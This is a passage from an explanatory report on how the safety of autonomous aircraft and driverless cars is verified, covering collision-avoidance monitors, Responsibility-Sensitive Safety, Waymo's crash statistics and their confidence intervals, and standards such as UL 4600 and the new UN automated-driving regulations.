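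Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and adds that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The saves are good evidence that the monitor works when pilots need it, but they can't confirm the 98% figure without a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. The US Navy is about to install the system on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s will get it too.

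Auto GCAS's environment is unusually easy to model because terrain does not move, engineers know how an F-16 climbs, and the sky above the aircraft is nearly always empty.

Auto GCAS takes over completely, if briefly. A newer kind of monitor blends its own commands with the pilot's. In September 2024, researchers tried one on a modified F-16 in California, as described by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It uses a control barrier function, a number calculated from the aircraft's state that is positive while the aircraft can still stay within its limits and falls to zero at the last moment when it can. To calculate this number, h, the program simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds how close the aircraft would come to a limit. It then sends the aircraft this command:

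(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = exp(−βh)

The constant β sets how close to a limit the program begins to intervene. If β is 1, the backup manoeuvre has 5% of the control when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h is 0. The pilot hardly notices the system far from a limit, but it gradually takes control near one.

The researchers completed 14 tests in which a pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. It also stayed out of forbidden airspace. But the force on the pilot exceeded its limit several times, by a fraction of the force of gravity, because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest allowing a larger margin or using a better model.

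Fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, so the tests mainly show that the method can work on a real aircraft. The tests were also easier than many real uses, because the boundaries were imaginary lines whose positions the computer knew exactly, and the system did not have to detect a hazard.

### When monitors conflict

An aircraft may need separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and bad weather. Mark Skoog, who led NASA's work on the subject, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor for every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it supervised. Skoog's team therefore kept the monitors separate. Each one estimates how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control, and the monitor that predicts the worst consequences gets control.

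This keeps each monitor simple, but proofs about each monitor do not amount to a proof about all of them together. For example, a terrain monitor might command a climb to avoid a hill and send the aircraft straight towards another one. The rule can select the less harmful collision, but engineers still have to find out how often such conflicts would occur and whether acting earlier would avoid them.

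### Where monitors stop helping

A monitor needs a safe fallback to trigger. For a car, the usual fallback is to stop. This works well on a quiet street but may not on a freeway with no hard shoulder. Suppose the car stops just beyond a bend, where a truck driver travelling at 25 metres per second can see only 80 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 116 metres to stop, so it will hit the car from behind, even though the car avoided whatever was in front of it. A fallback may therefore need its own restrictions, such as keeping the car off roads where it cannot stop safely.

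A monitor is also of little use if it receives the same wrong information as the controller. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on that software calculates that the road is clear. Suppose the main system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a monitor with its own radar misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million pedestrians. But if one in ten of the main system's misses happens in conditions where the radar also misses the pedestrian, both miss about one pedestrian in 92,000, or 11 times as many. As with separately written programs, engineers have to measure how often the two fail together.

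False alarms can cause accidents. Suppose a car's monitor prevents one crash in 10,000 hours but also brakes sharply for no reason once an hour, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a crash. The monitor would cause ten times as many crashes as it prevents. If it braked unnecessarily only once in 100 hours, it would prevent ten times as many as it causes. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's command for combat aircraft, therefore specifies that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

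False alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones. The Washington controllers had a system that warned them when aircraft were getting too close. During the half hour before the collision, its alarm was audible in the background of 18 of their radio transmissions. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alarms are unnecessary. The controller took about six seconds to respond to the alarm for the two aircraft that collided, partly because of a conversation with another helicopter's crew. Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce false alarms but leave less time to respond to real ones.

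### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves about a car

Drivers and pedestrians share the road with a driverless car, so its maker cannot fence them out. Instead, the maker can state how badly other people might behave and prove that the car can cope with that. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of such rules. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

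minimum gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

Here v is the following car's speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The following car may accelerate at up to a during its response time, t, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B.

Take the two cars from the ModelPlex example, at 25 and 15 metres per second. Suppose the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 5 and B is 8. The minimum gap is then:

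12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 14.1 ≈ 66 metres

If the driverless car keeps this distance and the car in front brakes as hard as the rule allows, the two cars will not collide. The 50-metre gap in the earlier example would have broken the rule, so the driverless car would have had to slow down before the other driver braked.

But if the car in front hits a parked truck and stops almost instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the driverless car may need 80 metres, so it could crash even while obeying the rule. If the rules assume that a child behind a parked van runs no faster than 2 metres per second, the car could hit a child who runs at 4. When another driver cuts in too closely, the rules require the driverless car to restore a safe distance, but they treat the other driver as responsible for any crash that happens first.

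The proof therefore shows that the car will not cause certain kinds of crash, as long as other people stay within the assumed limits and the car measures their positions and speeds correctly. Wider limits cover more real behaviour, but they require the car to leave larger gaps, and other drivers will move into them. Lowering B from 8 to 4 would reduce the minimum gap from 66 metres to 52, which would be more practical in heavy traffic, but the proof would then not cover an ordinary emergency stop on a dry road.

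Rules like these are useful because they give engineers something definite to measure. If people near the car exceed a limit once in 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of these events kills someone, there will be one death per million hours, ten times the European figure. The maker has to get both rates from real traffic, because the proof doesn't provide them.

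## Using operating experience where no model is trusted

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough for some of these rates to be measured directly. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they were involved in 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 95%. This result doesn't rely on a model of pedestrians, but it applies only to the streets, weather and software involved in those miles.

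The number of crashes follows from these figures. The exact reduction is 94.82%, so if human drivers would have had E serious crashes:

0.9482 × E = 55, so E ≈ 58

Waymo's cars therefore had about three. With so few crashes, the count depends heavily on chance. An average of 0.62 crashes would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 58 gives a 95% interval of 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

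### Where the 58 comes from

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 0.6 serious crashes per million miles downtown and 0.2 elsewhere, and do 10% of their driving downtown, so their average is 0.24. If Waymo's cars do half of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.40.

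The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so if it used the rate of 1.9 as its benchmark, a fleet that drove exactly like people would look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

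About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for injuries of any severity to allow for this. Its cars had 82% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark, or about 74% fewer without the correction. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, but it would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include the human rate.

A harder objection is that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, while British law compares driverless cars with careful and competent drivers. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles made a slightly stricter comparison by leaving out older cars, but it still included drunk drivers. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model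 years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles.

### What other researchers found

Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that the British government cited on pedestrians and cyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

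*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes from all the companies testing or running such cars. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, and excluded the 78% that seemed too minor. Waymo's cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. This rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below the human rate.

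Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. This may be partly because Teoh and colleagues averaged the human rate over the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the dense streets where the taxis spend much of their time. For cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

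Teoh and colleagues considered Waymo's car the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly to another 5. Such judgements call for caution, however. The companies write the crash reports themselves, and when Jang used a language model to read these reports, the model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact indicated that it was.

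Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people could be hurt in the 31 of 64 crashes where nobody was inside Waymo's car. Across all companies, Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% below the benchmark. This is good evidence that empty cars don't account for the whole difference in injuries, though a fleet that always carried passengers would probably have a somewhat higher injury rate.

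### What the miles show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, assuming that nobody died and the system stayed the same throughout. Waymo's total is close to that, but there have been deaths and its system has changed.

The first fatal crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and that a passenger in one of the other cars died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* concludes that Waymo was not at fault.

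In September 2025 an 18-year-old motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, collided with a Waymo that was slowing to turn right. Seconds later, a Chevrolet Camaro struck the rider, and its driver left the scene. Detectives traced a 19-year-old woman who had been in a tavern beforehand, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025). Waymo told the federal regulator, in an account reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, that its car was signaling and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner.

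A pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone threw the man about 30 feet into the path of a Waymo, which had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph. He hit the Waymo's left rear. Police said nobody was at fault, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). The figures for the Waymo's speed came from the company.

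Statisticians count such crashes regardless of fault, because the human benchmark also includes drivers hit by someone else. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles partly because they count both vehicles in a two-vehicle fatal crash.

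Human drivers, at a rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are the only fatal ones in those miles, Waymo's rate is about a third of the human one. But the 95% interval runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate, so the cars could still be slightly more dangerous than people. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. With no further fatal crashes, the interval would exclude the human rate at a total of about 330 million miles. A third fatal crash would raise that total to about 400 million.

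### Companies with fewer miles

Suppose a smaller company's cars had driven 5 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance. By the 3/r rule, the company's rate could be almost three times the human rate.

The company could learn more by counting crashes that caused an injury of any severity, since human drivers would have had 19 of them. If its cars had four, the confidence interval for their rate would be 6% to 54% of the human rate. Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million miles.

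Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate even their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police among the driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Most were in San Francisco, where human drivers had 2.4 such crashes per million miles. Cruise's rate would have been 4.1 per million miles if its cars had driven 10 million miles, but 1.4, well below the human rate, if they had driven 30 million.

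Outside analysts may also have to estimate mileage for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated the miles driven in four cities from totals Waymo had announced. Depending on the mileage estimate, the cars had between 4.8 and 6.3 reported crashes per million miles.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

These calculations ignore anything engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend beliefs that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend. For example, they might be 90% confident that a car causes at most one death in 10 billion miles (10⁻¹⁰ per mile). The method then uses the least favourable set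 of beliefs that fits this statement.

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, close to the American death rate. The least favourable beliefs put the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻¹⁰, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so help the car's case. They put the other 10% just above 10⁻⁸. A car with that rate fails the requirement, but it is harder to expose by driving than one with a higher rate. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the requirement are:

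(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × exp(−10⁻¹⁰ × n) ÷ exp(−10⁻⁸ × n)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so:

9 × exp(9.9 × 10⁻⁹ × n) = 19

n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (9.9 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 75 million miles

Without the earlier evidence, the 3/r rule requires 300 million. The saving depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start:

| Earlier confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ | Miles needed without a death |
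|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 94% | 19 million |

The claimed rate matters much less. If the engineers were 90% confident of only 10⁻⁹, about ten times safer than human drivers, they would need 83 million miles instead of 75 million.

So it is important to justify the 90%, but there is no very good way to do that for a driverless car. No driving simulator is trusted to estimate death rates. A proof covers only the situations that satisfy its assumptions. If eight earlier designs had all achieved the rate, the formula for a method's track record would give 90% for the ninth, but nobody has confirmed that even one driverless car has achieved it.

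A record of few serious injuries is probably the best evidence available. Waymo's record suggests that its cars may also be much less deadly than human drivers, although fatal crashes can have different causes. If engineers use that record to support the 90% starting confidence, the 75 million miles must come after it, or they would use the same evidence twice. They also must not overstate their starting confidence, because someone who should have started with 50% would have only 68% after 75 million clean miles, not 95%.

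One death during the test would leave no confidence, because the least favourable beliefs would then put the 90% at a rate of zero, which the death rules out. Engineers can avoid this by assuming a minimum rate above zero, on the grounds that no car in traffic can be perfectly safe, but they have to defend the minimum too. They should also decide before the test whether to count a death like the one in San Francisco, where the car was standing still. If they leave such deaths out, they have to remove similar ones from the human benchmark.

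### When the software changes

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that dividing them by version would leave too few miles in each group, and that researchers likewise combine data from several manufacturers when they study emergency brakes. Combining the miles is a fair way to measure the fleet's record so far, but a regulator deciding about next month's software needs to know how safe that software will be.

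Updates are often meant to fix faults that earlier versions drove millions of miles with. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* describes a recall of 672 vehicles in 2024, after one hit a utility pole, and another of 1,212 in May 2025, because the vehicles had trouble detecting barriers such as chains and gates. Such a fix probably makes the cars safer, but miles driven before it can't show that it introduced no new fault.

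Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. If each software version were in use for four weeks, it would cover about 15 million miles. Human drivers would have had about three serious crashes over that distance, so even a record of no serious crashes would barely be enough to show that the version was safer than human drivers. If an update raised the cars' serious-crash rate to ten times the rate recorded so far, there would still be an 18% chance of no serious crash in those four weeks.

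Several months of driving are more informative. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over 170.7 million miles, a 92% reduction, which also implies three crashes. The cars apparently had no more serious crashes in the next six months, when they drove another 100 million miles and human drivers would have had about 20. The upper confidence bound on their crash rate for those six months alone is therefore 15% of the human rate. The count could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it has the police report.

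A company can also argue that an update did not make the system less safe. If it is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe, the chance that either claim is wrong is at most 15%, so it can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the target. After three such updates with no new evidence, the guaranteed confidence is only 65%. To keep its confidence from falling, the company has to gain about as much from road testing as it loses through updates.

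### When the cars move to a new city

Waymo's results differ considerably between the five cities in its data. The numbers of serious crashes below follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Serious crashes with Waymo | Reduction in all injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 71% |
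| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 87% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two. The cars' true rate there could therefore be more than 50% above the human rate and still be compatible with having had no serious crashes. Most of the confidence that the cars are safe in Atlanta comes from their results elsewhere and from data on less serious injuries.

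It is reasonable to expect good results in a sixth city that resembles these five. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to new locations, and none of Waymo's five cities gets much snow.

A fault can be almost harmless in one city and deadly in another. Suppose a car drives into any deep water it meets, and one in ten of these incidents kills someone. In a desert city where the car meets deep water once in 100 million miles, the fault causes one death in a billion miles, and the company would probably not notice it. In a wetter city where the car meets deep water once in a million miles, the fault causes one death in ten million miles, about nine times the American death rate.

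The old record is more useful when a company moves its cars to an easier city. If every dangerous situation is at least as rare in the new city as in the old one, the failure rate can't be higher, and the old confidence bound still applies. But to check this, engineers need to know which situations are dangerous and how often each occurs in both cities, which is much of the information a model of the environment would provide.

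### Near misses

Because serious crashes are so rare, developers often measure events that might predict them, such as hard braking or close passes. The link between the two is:

crash rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become crashes

Developers can measure the near-miss rate within days, but they have to wait for crashes to learn what share of near misses end in a crash. An update can also change that share. Suppose a car has 1,000 near misses per million miles. Of these, 990 are harmless hesitations and ten are late reactions to pedestrians. One in 100 late reactions ends in a crash. If an update removes 900 of the hesitations, near misses fall by 90%, but the car still hits a pedestrian once every ten million miles.

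Such a prediction can be far off even when it starts from real injuries. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with an injury of any severity, and three of these, or one in 61, were serious. In the human benchmark, about one in 18 injury crashes is serious. Someone who applied that share to Waymo's 183 crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number.

One likely reason is that Waymo's cars have different kinds of crash from human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark, and its cars have almost eliminated intersection crashes, which are often more violent. Using the human share overstated the risk for Waymo, but it could understate the risk for a car that brakes well in traffic but overlooks pedestrians at night.

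Another common measure is the disengagement, when a safety driver takes over from the software during testing. Companies have cited falling disengagements as a sign of progress, but the number also depends on the driver's caution and the route, and a company could lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene. A falling trend therefore can't support a claim about the crash rate. Near misses work better as a warning. If hard braking doubles after an update, the company has good reason to withdraw the update without waiting for a crash.

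### Miles or scenarios

Some researchers think that miles alone, however many, have little value as evidence. A car can drive a million miles on quiet streets without meeting a child who runs out from behind a van. On a test track, engineers can stage that scene with a dummy at many speeds and distances in one day, and they know exactly what they have tested, which they could not learn from a mileage total.

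Strict reliability targets strengthen this argument. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. To demonstrate such a rate at an average of 30 mph, a company would have to drive 9 billion miles without a failure.

Other researchers object that scenarios without known frequencies cannot yield a failure rate. A car that passes 9,990 of 10,000 scenarios scores 99.9%, however often the ten it fails come up on the road. If each comes up once in 10 billion miles, the car will fail once in a billion miles, but if each comes up once in 10 million miles, it will fail once in a million.

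One Waymo scenario test partly answers this objection. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These scenarios do have known frequencies, since each represents a real crash in a known place and period. But human drivers caused all of them, so the test could not include a crash that only a driverless car would have, such as one that begins when the software misreads a construction zone.

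Scenario testing is the faster way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often each situation arises on the road, which a regulator needs to know to estimate a failure rate. A company with a large fleet can get those frequencies from its own driving records. If its cars have met a certain situation 27 times in 271 million miles, the situation arises about once in 10 million miles, give or take 20%. If the car then handles 3,000 varied, realistic versions of it without failing, engineers can be fairly confident that the situation causes less than one failure in 10 billion miles.

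This doesn't work for a situation the cars have never encountered. By the 3/r rule, something absent from all 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. If it killed one person each time, it would by itself cause about as many deaths per mile as all driving in the United States does now.

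## Writing a standard where no model is established

A regulator can judge a collision-avoidance system by its results against the accepted encounter model. Driverless cars have no such model, and most companies that apply for approval have driven far fewer miles than Waymo. A standard for driverless cars therefore has to require other evidence. It can set fixed tests, prescribe how developers work, or require a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the product is safe. Most standards combine these approaches, and each approach can fail when nobody can list the situations the product will meet.

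### Fixed tests

Fixed tests are cheap to run and hold every developer to the same criterion, such as whether a car stops before it reaches a dummy. But developers can improve a product's test results without making it much safer.

Even without cheating, manufacturers may improve a product mainly in the conditions that a test covers. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars into a barrier that hit only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. Four years later the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. Volkswagen did cheat, by selling diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test, partly because the steering wheel stayed still, and turned their pollution controls fully on. On the road the cars emitted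 up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Suppose a driverless car can meet 10,000 equally common kinds of dangerous situation and mishandles 500 of them. A standard tests 100 kinds, and the car fails five. The developer fixes those five and earns a perfect score, but 495 faults remain, so the car is only 1% safer.

A regulator can make this harder by drawing the tests at random from a large secret pool. If the car passes 300 such tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that it mishandles less than about 1% of the pool. But the pool will still lack any test its writers did not think of.

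Even agreeing on what belongs in a list can be difficult. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users in new United Nations rules for driverless cars. Some experts asked whether the cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed deciding on the definition.

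Fixed tests still make a good minimum. A car that hits a dummy in daylight doesn't need a longer assessment.

### Prescribed processes

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise in a road vehicle when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are dangerous. Engineers deal with the known dangerous ones by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

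This approach is sensible, but nobody can directly count the dangerous situations that engineers haven't found yet. A team that stops because it has run out of time could have much the same records as one that stops because it has found nearly all the dangerous situations.

A standard can partly correct this by requiring developers to count surprises. The statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The number of kinds of event seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven, estimates how often testers will meet a new kind. Suppose test cars drive 10 million miles and meet 50 kinds of unlisted situation exactly once, and others repeatedly. Testers should then expect about five new kinds per million miles. If one in 1,000 such surprises kills someone, surprises alone will cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly half the total American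 rate of road deaths. The estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in similar conditions and that someone notices each surprise. The share of surprises that kill someone is also hard to know in advance.

Prescribed processes can also produce documents instead of evidence. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives the example of Common Criteria, a security certification that Microsoft obtained for its operating systems. The certification cost more than Microsoft's own security measures, and the company believed it was far less effective. In Panama in 2001, patients died of overdoses from a radiotherapy machine that American regulators had certified.

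The National Research Council's 2007 study explains why inspecting the process works better for factories than for software. A factory makes many nearly identical items, so a sample shows what the process produces. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, and even an organisation with an excellent process can produce a seriously flawed program.

Defenders of prescribed processes can point to aviation's good record with development assurance, though that record comes from experienced companies making familiar products. A process can also stop a team from forgetting a step, which is valuable even if completing every step proves little about the result.

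### Safety cases

The National Research Council's committee wanted developers to make explicit claims and support them with direct evidence. A claim has to state which property the system will have, how dependable that property will be, and what the developer assumes about the system's environment. Instead of claiming that "the car is safe," a developer could start with "On mapped streets in Phoenix, in dry weather, at up to 35 mph, the car injures pedestrians no more often than careful drivers do." The developer would then have to explain how it knows this and who is responsible for keeping the car off the streets when it rains.

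The claim should be about what people care about, even when something inside the software is easier to check. For a radiotherapy machine, Jackson would claim that the patient never receives an excessive dose. A claim that the program calculates the beam settings correctly is weaker, because the beam could still differ from the settings. The committee also counts people as part of the system. If an aircraft is safe only when its pilots obey an instruction, the developer has to include evidence of how often they obey it.

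The committee lets developers choose their methods, but it admits that the evidence it wants would be hard to produce even with the best current practice. Some systems might have to do less, and others might be impossible to build to the required standard. Making the claim explicit early helps developers discover these problems. The FAA once specified that a new air traffic control system could be out of service for only three seconds a year. According to Jackson, collecting the data to show that the system met this limit would have taken ten years. The agency later changed the limit to five minutes, and eventually cancelled the system after spending several billion dollars.

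UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies this approach to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Koopman, the engineer who objects to judging cars by average deaths alone, led the writing. The standard gives long lists of hazards and mistakes that the developer must address or explain why they don't apply, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark or acceptable death rate. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false claim. If the safety case relies on the car detecting pedestrians at 50 metres, the developer could count how often it first detects one at only 20 metres.

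The main danger is that a safety case becomes a one-sided argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and they misjudged the hazard that probably caused the fire, fuel near a hot air duct.

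Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, argues that safety cases encourage this mistake, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Supporters reply that a case can include the strongest objections, and that an assessor can be paid to find more. This reply is convincing only if the assessor has enough time, technical knowledge and independence. The National Research Council's committee suggests that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as preparing it. That makes review affordable, but the assessor then has far fewer resources than the developer.

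A safety case still seems the best basis for a standard in an open environment, because it has to state assumptions such as "our simulated pedestrians behave like real ones", which an assessor can reject. If the standard instead prescribes a fixed test or a process, it is easy to overlook that the model is missing.

### The new United Nations rules

Governments have mostly reached the same conclusion. In June 2026 a UN forum approved two matching sets of rules for automated driving, under separate treaties because countries regulate cars differently. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone sells it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

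The first set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, took effect on 24 June with votes from China, the EU, Britain, the United States and others, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but it does not by itself change any country's law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles in advance, and is still a draft. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. But a United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

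The rules contain few numbers. One requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the safety case as the central part of the draft. Manufacturers must define the operating conditions, identify hazards, and show that no unreasonable risk remains. They must also have an audited safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for handling risk throughout a vehicle's life.

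Simulation can count as evidence alongside track and road tests. Authorities assess whether the simulator is credible and can demand more tests. A late amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limits. This is a good requirement, but the rules don't set a maximum error, so each authority must decide how much error to accept.

The cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain how they apply this comparison, with no presumption that one method is better than another. One company could compare crash rates while another compares reaction times in chosen scenarios. This flexibility is understandable because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers, but it could lead two authorities to different decisions about the same car.

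After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a recorder for this purpose.

Officials are already working on gaps. In October 2026 Britain listed requirements in No. 185 without a matching assessment, and assessments without a matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to steer. Investigators may not be able to tell why such a model made a mistake, and a safety case that covers perception and planning separately would not fit it.

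The European Commission presented research on indicators for monitoring cars in use, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time. Such an indicator could help compare two fleets, but it would make a poor alarm. If an indicator flagged 80% of crashes and 20% of ordinary minutes, and there was one crash in 100,000 minutes, it would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it flagged.

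In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". That is fair, because the rules establish which topics manufacturers' arguments must cover, and authorities will have to learn which arguments to accept.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

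| Rules | Evidence before use | What simulation may count for | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Audited safety management, a safety case, track and road tests | Part of the safety case, if the simulator is credible and its limits are documented | Continuous monitoring, reports of dangerous events, a recorder in each car |
| European Union | Approval by an authority that audits the manufacturer, reviews its evidence and tests the vehicle | Part of the evidence, after a credibility assessment | Reports to the authorities on safety in service |
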